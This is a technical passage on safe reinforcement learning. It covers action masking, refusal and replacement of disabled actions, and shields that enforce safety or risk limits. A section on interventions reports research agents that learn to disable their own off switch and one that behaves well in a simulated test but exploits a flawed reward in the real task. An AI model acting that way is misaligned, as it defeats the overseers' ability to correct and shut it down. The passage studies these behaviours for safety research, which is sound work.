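A supervisor outputs a set of admissible actions, and designers have to decide what happens when the learner prefers an action outside that set. The software can remove disabled actions before the learner chooses, reject a disabled choice and make the learner choose again, or replace the choice with an admissible action. All three methods keep the robot from turning right twice in a row, but they give it different experiences, so what it learns about the disabled turn also differs.

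### Three interfaces

Let π(a) be the probability that the agent's policy gives to action a before any restriction, and let p be the total probability of the admissible actions.

- Masking removes the disabled actions before the agent chooses. Each admissible action then has the probability π(a)/p.
- Refusal lets the agent propose any action, turns down a disabled one without executing it, and asks for a new proposal.
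- Replacement also lets the agent propose any action, but executes a fallback action in place of a disabled one. If the fallback rule selects a with probability ρ(a), an admissible action a occurs with probability π(a) + (1 − p)ρ(a).

Work on shields uses different names for masking and replacing. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines a pre-shield, which masks actions, as a function from a state to a set of actions, and a post-shield, which replaces them, as a function from a state and a chosen action to the action that the agent executes. A mask can leave different actions available on different visits to the same state, as it does under Chen's supervisor.

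Heck and colleagues describe how to turn a post-shield into a pre-shield by collecting the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. The reverse conversion also needs a rule for picking the fallback action. Masking and refusal only disable actions, as supervisors do in the original theory. A post-shield also chooses a replacement action, which makes it more like the supervisors that can force events.

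Suppose the robot has just turned right, so a second right turn is disabled, but its policy still favours one. The interfaces lead to these probabilities for its next action:

| | Left | Forward | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with no supervisor | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Masking | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| Refusal, with repeated draws | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| Replacement, always by "forward" | 9% | 91% | 0% |
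| Replacement, by a random admissible action | 42% | 58% | 0% |

Refusal gives the same action probabilities as masking. If p is the probability that a proposal is allowed, the agent executes an allowed action a after exactly k refusals with probability (1 − p)^k π(a), and summing over k gives π(a)/p. The agent needs 1/p proposals on average, which is about three here. An agent that always proposes its top-ranked action will be refused every time if that action is disabled. If the software excludes refused actions from later proposals, the final probabilities stay the same and the average falls to 1.67 proposals.

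Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, consider an agent that may propose again after a refusal, with a penalty for each new proposal. They show that the maximally permissive supervisor can hinder this agent far more than a stricter supervisor that is also safe, because an action that is safe in itself can lead to a situation where the agent keeps proposing disabled actions.

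### What masking does to the gradient

So far the learner has mostly been a table of action values. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead. A neural network gives each action a score z(a), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The robot's probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67% come from scores of 0, 1 and 2. After the robot takes an action and receives a return G, the method pushes that action's score by G(1 − π(a)) and every other action's score by −Gπ(b), both scaled by a learning rate. A positive return therefore makes the action more likely.

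Programs for large strategy games had used masks with policy gradient methods for years, usually with only a few sentences of explanation. Huang and Ontañón (2020) worked out what the masks do in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Before applying the softmax, the program replaces each masked action's score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. The action's probability becomes practically zero, and so does the gradient with respect to its original score.

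If the masked robot goes forward and receives a return of 1, the score for "forward" rises by 0.27 before scaling, the score for "left" falls by the same amount, and the score for "right" doesn't change. Huang and Ontañón proved that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy gradient theorem applies.

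A program might mistakenly pick actions from the masked probabilities but compute the gradient from the unmasked ones, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. In the example, the score for "forward" then rises by 0.76, while "left" loses 0.09 and "right" loses 0.67, although the robot never tried to turn right. With a return of −1 the signs reverse, so the disabled action becomes more likely each time another action goes badly. Many programs first subtract the average return, so that only unusually good or bad outcomes change the scores. If that average is accurate for the masked policy, the error cancels out over many updates, but each update still changes the disabled action's score when it shouldn't.

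### Which action gets the credit

With replacement, the robot may choose one action and execute another. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish four ways to learn from such a step. The program can assign the reward to the chosen action, assign it to the executed action, or subtract a penalty and assign the result to the chosen action. It can also make two updates, one that assigns the reward to the executed action and one that assigns the penalized reward to the chosen action.

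Suppose the robot chooses "right", the post-shield executes "forward", and the return is 1. The penalty in this example is 3, which turns the return into −2. The scores then change as follows:

| Credit | Left | Forward | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | −0.09 | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Executed action | −0.09 | +0.76 | −0.67 |
| Chosen action, with penalty | +0.18 | +0.49 | −0.67 |

Crediting the chosen action suits on-policy learners, which learn from actions their current policy selected. The update correctly measures what happens when the policy proposes a right turn and the shield overrides it. But it also makes the robot more likely to propose right turns, because proposing one led to a good result.

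If an on-policy learner credits the executed action, it learns from data that its policy didn't produce. The policy chooses "forward" 24% of the time, but a shield that always falls back on "forward" raises this to 91%. The gradient formula is based on the 24%, so positive returns push the policy towards the fallback even if a left turn would be just as good. As with naive masking, subtracting an accurate average return reduces this bias.

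Off-policy learners such as Q-learning can learn from actions chosen by any source, so crediting the executed action causes them no such trouble. But the earlier choice between a maximum over all next actions and one over only the enabled actions still matters. Suppose the three actions in the next state have values 0, 1 and 2, and the action with value 2, "right", is disabled. With a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum over all three actions gives a target of −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, while a maximum over the two enabled actions gives −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. Krasowski and colleagues use the maximum over enabled actions for masked Q-learning.

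| Credit | Maximum over | What the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action | All actions | The task with no supervisor |
| Executed action | Enabled actions | The best behaviour under the rule |
| Chosen action | All actions | The best proposals, given how the shield replaces them |

If Q-learning updates the entry for the action the agent chose, rather than the one executed, the entry for a disabled action takes on the value of its fallback. This is harmless while the shield stays in place and the table has an entry for each product state. If the table covers only environment states, the entry for "right" in some cell would mix the results of real right turns with those of forward moves that the post-shield substituted.

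A penalty signals to either kind of learner that it proposed an inadmissible action. It doesn't lower the best achievable return, because the agent can always propose a suitable admissible action itself. But this too assumes the agent can tell when an action is disabled. If it sees only the cell, and the supervisor disables "right" on half of its visits there, a penalty of 3 lowers the apparent value of "right" by 1.5 on average. The agent may then avoid right turns even when the rule permits them. Masking with an unrestricted maximum doesn't have this side effect.

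### Masking against refusal

Most of the evidence on masking comes from games, where the rules make many actions invalid in a given situation. A game usually ignores an invalid action and lets the player choose again at the next step. Comparing masked with unmasked training in a game therefore means comparing masking with refusal, where each refusal uses up a step.

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small real-time strategy game, with a reward of 1 for each resource collected and another for each one delivered. A randomly chosen unit is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map and 0.34% of the time on a 24 × 24 map. They compared masking, naive masking, and refusal with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with 500,000 training steps and four runs for each setting.

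| Map | Masking | Naive masking | Refusal, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 0.5 |

Masked agents found their first reward within 0.08% of the training time on every map. On the largest map, agents whose invalid actions were refused without a penalty ended up selecting an invalid unit about 198 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. Penalties mostly stopped the invalid choices, but the agents still collected almost no reward. Agents given the largest penalty did worst overall, apparently because it discouraged exploration.

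Naive masking did surprisingly well, and on the smallest map its agent learned to fetch extra resources from the far side. But its policy changed much more between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. The masks covered only the choice of units, so masked agents could still pick an invalid direction or target type.

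Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for why refusal works so badly. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then descend. "Descend" does nothing in the corridor, so every update there lowers the action's score. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so the score also falls at the staircase before the agent has reached it. When the agent does arrive, it hardly ever tries to descend.

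They prove a bound on this effect for policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features. If n actions start out equally likely and the updates lower one action's score in the unvisited state by a total of K, that action's probability there is at most e^(−K)/n. The proof uses the fact that the score changes in each update sum to zero. If the scores start at zero, their exponentials therefore sum to at least n after the updates, while the action's own exponential has shrunk to e^(−K). With 43 actions and K = 5, the probability is at most 0.016%.

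The bound requires that the invalid action be worse than some valid one in every state visited so far, and that the network's representation of the new state overlap with those of the old ones. A bonus for random behaviour can keep the probability above a minimum, but it slows learning.

In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell without masks from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With masks, it was between 50% and 100%. The game does not penalize invalid actions, so the wasted steps alone were enough to cause the drop.

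The final scores differed much less. After a billion steps, the largest network averaged 45.6 with masks and 43.9 without. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent scored slightly higher, with 19.2 against 18.9. Refusal apparently delays learning more than it limits the final score, at least when training is long enough. Huang and Ontañón's agents trained for only 500,000 steps, which may be why they never recovered.

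Suppression could be a serious problem when a supervisor rarely enables some action, such as when it permits a right turn only after ten "up" moves. If the supervisor refuses right turns instead of masking them, the agent will learn to stop proposing them long before it meets the condition, even if the rule covers every state-action pair in Chen's sense. Masking avoids this because a disabled action's score gets no gradient.

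### Replacement in control tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection, a form of replacement that executes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. They used two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They tested five common learning algorithms, three off-policy and two on-policy, with ten training runs each. All the safety mechanisms used the same precomputed set of safe states.

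All three safety mechanisms prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents still violated the limits after their training had converged. On the quadrotor task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward of the three and required fewer interventions than projection. For both replacement and projection, penalizing the action the agent originally chose gave the best reward and the fewest interventions. Agents trained this way also outperformed the unprotected agents' average.

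This result doesn't show that replacement is better than masking for a supervisor with a finite list of actions. Three of the five algorithms chose actions from a continuous range, for which no masking method existed. Krasowski and colleagues devised a simple one that shrinks the range to a box around the same centre, which can exclude many safe actions. Replacement may have ranked above masking largely because of that restriction.

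Crediting the executed action should suit off-policy learners, which were most of the learners tested, but it lowered performance under replacement and helped only under projection. The drop under replacement may occur because an agent that learns only from executed actions gets no direct information about unsafe actions, so it keeps proposing them and the shield keeps substituting random ones.

Penalties helped with the quadrotor but failed in the strategy game, probably because the two handled inadmissible choices differently. The quadrotor carried out a safe action instead and went on collecting rewards, so a penalized step still gave the agent other useful information. In the game, an inadmissible choice had no effect, and on the larger maps the agent rarely experienced anything except penalties.

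The choice of fallback also affects performance. A random safe action spreads exploration evenly, while a fixed one concentrates it. Pranger and Könighofer list other options, including the least risky action and the safe action with the highest learned value. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) had the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and their shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. This is essentially refusal with the agent making all its proposals in advance, although someone has to choose the list's length.

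Even the safe action with the highest learned value can be a poor choice if those values assume that nobody will intervene later, as the earlier detour example showed. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem with a simulation. Their shield works as follows:

1. It checks whether the agent's preferred behaviour would stay safe for the next N steps.
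2. If not, it copies the action values for all states that the agent could reach within N + 1 steps.
3. It simulates many moves in this region, replaces the unsafe ones, and updates the copied values with the results.
4. The agent chooses again from the updated values, and the shield checks that choice before executing it.

The simulated updates credit the proposed action with the outcome of its replacement, so the copied values account for future interventions. Safety doesn't depend on the quality of the simulation, because of the check in the last step. In grid worlds, even a short horizon could be enough to find the best route, and the method still worked when the environment changed, without further training. If the horizon is too short, the method can miss a later detour, but a longer horizon takes more computation.

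### When the supervisor is gone

An agent may behave perfectly under a mask without learning anything about the actions the mask hides. Suppose the scores for "left", "forward" and "right" again start at 0, 1 and 2, and the mask always hides "right" in this state. Training moves the other two scores by equal and opposite amounts until they reach, say, −0.97 for "left" and 1.97 for "forward". The masked robot then goes forward 95% of the time. The score for "right" is still 2, so if someone removes the mask, the robot turns right 49% of the time. In a neural network, the hidden score may drift as the shared parameters change, but not in response to evidence about right turns in this state.

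Huang and Ontañón trained agents with masks and then ran them without. Average returns fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where the agents selected an invalid unit about 150 times per episode. They still did far better on the larger maps than agents trained with penalties, so masked training had taught them something useful about the task, though not which units they could select.

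Zabounidis and colleagues report a much sharper drop, from 45.6 to −0.9 in Craftax, but they ran a different test. They replaced the true masks with the predictions of a classifier inside the network. In agents trained with masks alone, this classifier had apparently received no training, so the test may have imposed arbitrary masks instead of removing them. The result shows that the network's internal features didn't already separate valid from invalid situations, but it is weaker evidence of how the policy would act without restrictions.

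Their remedy is to train the classifier alongside the policy, giving more weight to the errors that would most change the agent's behaviour. This agent scored 48.8 with the true masks and 43.2 with its own predictions, roughly the same as an agent that had never had masks. The classifier was about 99% accurate, which may be good enough for a game, where an invalid action only wastes a step, but not for a rule that must always hold. Once the supervisor is gone, a right turn that it used to disable will happen if the agent chooses it, and may break the motor.

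Under a rule that covers the environment, as in Chen's theorem, the robot gathers evidence about right turns in every cell. If someone removes the supervisor, the robot may turn right twice in a row because right turns have worked well, rather than because it never learned about them. It still has no experience of the harm that the rule is meant to prevent.

Replacement can leave the agent dependent on its shield. If the program credits the fallback's reward to the action the agent chose, without a penalty, the agent may keep proposing a disabled action because the fallback is good. Without the shield, it would execute that action. A penalty directly discourages such proposals. In the quadrotor experiment, penalised agents had lower intervention rates, which suggests that they would cause fewer violations on their own, but this evidence is indirect because the rates were measured with the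 shield running.

### Learners that adapt to interventions

Designers may want an agent to learn as if nobody had intervened, especially if the interventions are temporary. Orseau and Armstrong call such an agent safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) summarises their requirement for a single agent, which is that the policy it eventually learns must have the same expected value whether or not interruptions occur during training. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already has this property and that a small change gives it to Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. Sarsa updates its values using the action it takes next, while Q-learning uses the best one.

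Langlois and Everitt show that whether a learner adapts to interventions does not depend simply on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. They define two versions of Sarsa for agents whose actions someone may change. "Virtual" Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, and "empirical" Sarsa uses the action the agent actually executes. Both are on-policy, but only the empirical version adapts.

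| Learner | What it uses to value the future | Response to interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action its policy selects | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action it executes | Adapts to later ones, but not to the current one |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of whole episodes | Adapts to all of them |

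Evolution strategies test many variants of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward. They don't use the structure of the task, so they handle an intervention like anything else that changes that total.

In the earlier experiment with a supervisor that tests policies in a simulation, virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flawed reward, as Q-learning did. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulated task, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt say that the learners with the lowest rewards are arguably preferable here, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the designers.

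Adapting can be harmless, as when a robot under a permanent rule about right turns plans a route that obeys the rule. It becomes a problem when the agent can influence the supervisor. In one grid world, an agent could disable its own off switch, and in another it could drink whisky that made its later moves erratic. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but left the switch alone, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies did the opposite.

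Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by changing which action the program records. Q-learning ignores an intervention if it records the action that was executed, but accounts for it if it records the action the agent chose. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only when the intervention depends on the agent's policy in its current state. It wouldn't work for a supervisor that examines the whole policy, such as the one that tested the agent in a simulation.

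## Shields and probabilistic safety

Shields block or replace actions much as a supervisor would, but they grew out of reactive synthesis, which derives a program from a specification of how it should respond to inputs from its environment. The program must meet the specification whatever inputs arrive. Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957, about 25 years before Ramadge and Wonham's work. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner solved a version in which the specification is a formula of temporal logic.

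### Two fields with nearly the same problem

Supervisory control and reactive synthesis developed largely apart. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2014) connected them formally in *Bridging the Gap between Supervisory Control and Reactive Synthesis*, for the case of one supervisor that sees every event. The fields differ in their assumptions about the plant, their definitions of finishing a task, and whether they look for the most permissive solution.

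Supervisory control starts from a plant that can generate only certain events. The basic form of reactive synthesis has no plant and lets the environment send any input at any time, so designers who know that some inputs never follow others must add this to the specification as an assumption. Ehlers and colleagues use a version of reactive synthesis that includes a plant and show that the basic supervisory control problem reduces to it.

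Nonblocking is harder to translate. A typical specification in reactive synthesis requires the robot to eventually reach its goal in every possible run. A nonblocking supervisor guarantees only that the robot can still reach the goal from wherever it is, so the robot may wander forever. A formula in linear temporal logic, the usual language of reactive synthesis, describes a single run, so it can't express what the robot could have done instead. Ehlers and colleagues therefore use computation tree logic, which can express nonblocking because it describes all the possible continuations of a run.

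This weaker requirement also explains why supervisory control has a most permissive solution where reactive synthesis often has none. A program that must guarantee the robot's arrival can let it wait up to any fixed number of steps before leaving. But a program that permits every finite wait also permits the robot to wait forever, which breaks the guarantee. If the robot only has to be able to arrive, waiting forever doesn't violate the requirement, and the program can permit everything that keeps the goal reachable.

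Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt (2020), in *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes*, describe supervision as a game in which the supervisor picks which events to enable and the plant picks one of them. They find that the game has a most permissive solution, which they call surprising because standard games of its type don't. Their game differs in being cooperative, since the supervisor relies on the plant to finish eventually. When the plant is a learning agent, its reward has to give it a reason to finish.

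Computer scientists have often accepted any program that works. *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Modal Logic* (2014) points out that Pnueli and Rosner's method doesn't produce a maximal solution. In *Compositional Supervisory Control via Reactive Synthesis and Automated Planning*, Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues translate supervisory control problems into reactive synthesis to find solutions that aren't maximal. Such solutions would usually be a poor choice for a learning agent, because the agent can't gain experience of an action that the supervisor disables needlessly.

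### The classical shield

Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 to correct the outputs of reactive systems while they run. Alshiekh and colleagues brought them to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their construction works roughly as follows:

1. Designers write the safety rule as an automaton, along with a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety.
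2. The product of the two becomes a game. The agent chooses an action, and the environment then chooses any outcome that the model allows.
3. The program deletes every state in which the agent has broken the rule. It then repeatedly deletes states in which every action could lead to a deleted state.
4. In each remaining state, the shield allows the actions whose possible outcomes all stay among the remaining states.

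One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose an open valve adds up to 2 litres per step and, once open, has to stay open for three steps. Opening it can add up to 6 litres if nobody draws water. The shield has to block "open" whenever the tank has room for less than 6 litres, even if the overflow would come only on the third step. They also tested shielding in grid worlds and on a simulated car. Their shielded agents obeyed the rules throughout training and often learned faster than unshielded ones.

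A shield for absolute safety follows the same logic as the deletion loop for supervisors. The environment's possible outcomes act as uncontrollable events, regardless of their probability. The shield blocks an action only if some outcome could force a violation later. As Heck and colleagues note, it therefore never interferes with an agent that is already certain to obey the rule, so it is maximally permissive.

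In the game used to compute a shield, the agent and the environment take turns, while a plant in supervisory control can generate controllable and uncontrollable events in any order. A shield must leave the agent at least one action, whereas a supervisor that only has to prevent violations may disable every controllable event. However, a shield for a pure safety rule doesn't ensure that the agent can still finish its task. For example, a robot that can only circle safely forever would satisfy the rule but fail the nonblocking test.

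### Allowing a little risk

Requiring absolute safety is often too strict. If every move near a ledge carries a tiny chance of a fall, a classical shield blocks all of them, and a robot may have no route left. One remedy is to block only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s, which the agent achieves if it acts as safely as possible from then on. The risk of taking action a in state s is

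risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Pranger and Könighofer enable an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. Designers can also limit the calculation to a fixed number of steps, such as the next 15, or replace the model's probabilities with an opponent that always picks the worst outcome.

Sometimes no action meets the threshold, even if the shield has been active from the start. Suppose the threshold δ is 1%, and an action has a 2% chance of leading to a state where even the safest action has a 50% risk. If its other outcomes carry no risk, the action's risk is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, so the shield allows it. If the agent does reach the risky state, every action there is far above the threshold, and the shield allows only those with the lowest risk.

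If the threshold is zero and the starting state is safe, the fallback is never needed. A zero-risk action leads only to states from which the agent can stay safe, so another zero-risk action is always available. The threshold rule then reduces to the classical shield.

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with and without shields in two grid worlds and averaged the results over five runs. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without sliding into lava. Its reward was 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava, and the tiles made it slip sideways with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava. The shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

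In the other grid world, an opponent tried to catch the agent. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 per step, and the shield's threshold was zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent and kept earning little. The shield guarded against the worst moves the opponent might make, although the opponent followed a fixed patrol route. This caution doesn't seem to have hurt the agent, probably because it no longer had to get caught to learn how to evade the opponent.

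### Small risks add up

A threshold limits the risk of each action, but not the risk of a whole episode. Under a threshold of 1%, an agent can take a 1% risk fifty times. Even if it is otherwise safe, its chance of an accident is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

Limits over a longer window have the same weakness. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, look for a set of states in which an agent can stay for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 5%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe over ten consecutive windows falls to about 60%.

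Designers could lower the threshold, but this may block far too much. Heck and colleagues show why with a small model, which could describe a robot on a building site. The robot can take a shortcut through a yard and, later, another down a ramp. Each shortcut has a 10% chance of an accident, as does the unavoidable last stretch of the route.

| Shortcuts taken | Risk for the whole trip |
|---|---|
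| None | 10% |
| Yard only | 19% |
| Ramp only | 19% |
| Both | 27.1% |

Suppose the risk limit for the whole trip is 20%, so the robot may take either shortcut but not both. The shortcut at the ramp has a risk of 19% regardless of how the robot got there. A threshold of 20% therefore allows both shortcuts, and a threshold of 18% blocks both. The shield should allow the ramp shortcut only if the robot skipped the one at the yard, so the right decision depends on the robot's history.

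The limit applies to the plan as a whole, before anyone knows whether the robot will get through the yard safely. A robot that has survived the yard is in no more danger on the ramp than one that went around, but robots that take both shortcuts have accidents on 27.1% of trips. Here a single bit of memory, which records whether the robot took the yard shortcut, would be enough to enforce the limit.

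### Why there is no best shield

Memory doesn't solve the next problem. Suppose a random event sends the robot to the north or south wing of a building with equal probability. Each wing has a careful route that never leads to an accident and a reckless one that always does. The probability of an accident may be at most 50%.

| Plan for the north wing | Plan for the south wing | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
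| careful | careful | 0% |
| reckless | careful | 50% |
| careful | reckless | 50% |
| reckless | reckless | 100% |

Only the plan in the last row exceeds the limit, so a maximally permissive shield should leave the other three alone. If the shield blocks the reckless route in the north wing, it interferes with the plan in the second row, which is within the limit. So it has to allow that route. By the same argument, it has to allow the reckless route in the south. But then it also allows the plan in the last row, whose risk is 100%.

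Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive here. They extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1 by adding one more random step at the start of the example.

The proof depends on the shield observing only the history so far and the agent's current choice, not what the agent would have done in the other wing. A shield that could inspect the agent's whole policy could block the plan that is reckless in both wings without blocking any others. Such inspection might be feasible for a small table of action values, but it would be much harder for a large neural network that changes throughout training.

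The result contrasts with the union property that gives every specification a largest controllable part. The union works for controllable languages because whether a string breaks the rule doesn't depend on which other strings are possible, whereas a probability limit applies to all the branches together. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that allows two policies must also allow every mixture of them, where a mixture is any policy whose histories are each possible under at least one of the two. If the limit is zero, mixing is safe, because each history of the mixture comes from a policy that never causes an accident. With any higher limit below 1, two acceptable policies can have an unacceptable mixture. The policies in the second and third rows of the table are an example.

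### Three compromises

Since no shield can do everything, Heck and colleagues define three kinds that each give something up.

The optimistic shield gives up safety. It works as if the agent would act as safely as possible in every branch it didn't enter, and it keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken:

extra risk = Σ Pr(h) · [risk(s, a) − V(s)].

The sum runs over the steps so far, and Pr(h) is the probability that the agent would reach that step. If the agent picks actions at random, the calculation uses the average risk of its choice. Once an action would raise the total above the limit minus the starting state's V, the shield allows only the safest actions.

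On the building site, the allowance is 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points. The yard uses 9 of them. The ramp would then use another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the shield correctly blocks it. If the robot skips the yard, the ramp uses 9 points and the shield correctly allows it. In the building with two wings, however, a reckless choice in either wing uses 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, which is exactly the allowance, so the shield allows it in both wings and the total risk is 100%.

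The pessimistic shield is always safe but blocks more actions than necessary. It works as if the agent would act as dangerously as possible in every other branch, and it allows more actions only after the agent has avoided enough risk. In the building, it blocks the reckless route in both wings. On the site, the worst possible plan has a risk of 27.1%, so the robot must first reduce that risk by 7.1 percentage points. Skipping the yard reduces it by 8.1, so the shield then allows the ramp. But the shield always blocks the yard, even for a robot that would have skipped the ramp.

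A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. In the building, one saturated shield allows the reckless route only in the north, and another allows it only in the south. Others allow it in both places with limited probability, such as up to 30% in the north and up to 70% in the south. Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many and none is the best, as can also happen with supervisors under partial observation.

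There is no known general method for computing a saturated shield, so Heck and colleagues approach one gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of an agent's past choices. For each choice, they calculate the highest risk any agent could reach if the shield also allowed it, and add the choice if that risk is within the limit. The order in which they consider the choices matters, because adding a useless one early can leave too little room under the limit for a better one later.

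The same procedure can run during operation, with an update after each episode. Updating in the middle of an episode would be unsafe because the robot would propose the reckless route and get immediate approval in whichever wing it entered. If the shield changes only between episodes, the wing where it allows the reckless route is already fixed when the random event occurs.

### How the shields compare

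Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks, the larger of which has about 87,000 states. In each task they used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid one and a random one, with three risk limits. The table gives the results for the greedy agents with a limit of 20%. Each cell shows the risk of an accident, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

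| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Threshold shield | Shield built from a log | The same, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 97% | 12.5%, 74% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% | 15.5%, 92% |
| Drone | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% | 5.4%, 24% |
| Larger drone task | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% | 0%, 16% |

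The threshold shield in this comparison blocks any action that would raise the lowest achievable risk by more than a set amount. In two of the four tasks it blocked nothing, and the agent exceeded the risk limit. Overall, the agent exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. In the larger drone task, the threshold shield did better than the shield built from a log, because it allowed more actions and the agent still stayed within the limit, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

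In the corridor, the classical shield, which enforces absolute safety, blocked 98% of the greedy agent's actions, even though the agent was already within the limit and an ideal shield would have blocked none of them. The pessimistic shield did hardly any better than the classical one in any task. The optimistic shield was often useless. For example, the random agent in the corridor had an accident 73% of the time with or without it, even when the limit was 5%.

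Memory usually helped the shield, as in the two drone tasks. The exception was power management, where a shield without memory needs fewer examples because it can approve an action once and reuse that approval on every later visit to the same state.

The main weakness of shields built from a log is their need for examples. For the random agent in the smaller drone task, a million steps of data produced a shield that was no more permissive than the classical one, presumably because the agent rarely repeated a history. This matters for reinforcement learning because an agent that has just started to explore behaves much like a random one. The agents in these tests also had fixed policies, so the experiments don't show how well the shields would keep up with an agent that is still learning, though their safety guarantee doesn't depend on the policy.

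Computing time was less of a problem. Even the shields that updated themselves answered at least 700 queries per second, compared with more than 2,000 for the classical shield, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

Even a perfect shield of this kind limits the risk only per episode. With a limit of 1%, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes could still have about 100 accidents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage an accident does, and it probably isn't if each one breaks a robot's motor.

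### When the agent cannot see where it is

All these shields depend on the current state, which a robot with poor sensors may not know. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) again requires absolute safety and bases the shield on the belief support, the set of all states the agent might be in. After each action, the program finds every state the agent could have reached from the old set and keeps those that fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if it is safe from every state in the set. If a robot may be in either of two cells and there is a pit to the right of one of them, the shield blocks "right".

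This requires designers to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The shield also observes every action the agent takes, even if it can't observe the result. This avoids the conflict in the earlier loading ramp example, because a largest solution exists when a supervisor can observe every event it can disable.

The difficulty is the number of possible sets, which is about a million for an environment with 20 states. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it. They prove that the agent then never reaches an unsafe state, provided that the parts cover the whole environment and include all starting states. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent always has an allowed action, since the shields may together block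 every action. Separately designed supervisors have the same problem.

Their shields also aim to keep the goal within reach, so they are closer to nonblocking supervisors than pure safety shields are. They tested the shields with five learning algorithms on four tasks: crossing a maze with traps, driving a rover with limited fuel, escaping a faster robot, and intercepting one.

| | Violations during training | Violations after training | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
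|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| One shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Several smaller shields | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

The shields may not fully explain the higher success rates. The belief support summarises the agent's history, and Carr and colleagues note that giving the agent this summary can also speed up learning. Comparing the shielded agent with an unshielded one that receives the same summary would separate the two effects.

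Dividing the environment saved a lot of time on larger problems. For a 16 × 16 maze, the computation took 1,504 seconds instead of 6,314, and for a 20 × 20 maze it took 1,605 seconds, while computing a single shield timed out. The largest environment with a stated size that only the divided method could handle has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest one a single shield could cover. This is a smaller gain than the two orders of magnitude that Carr and colleagues report.

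## Where the supervisor comes from

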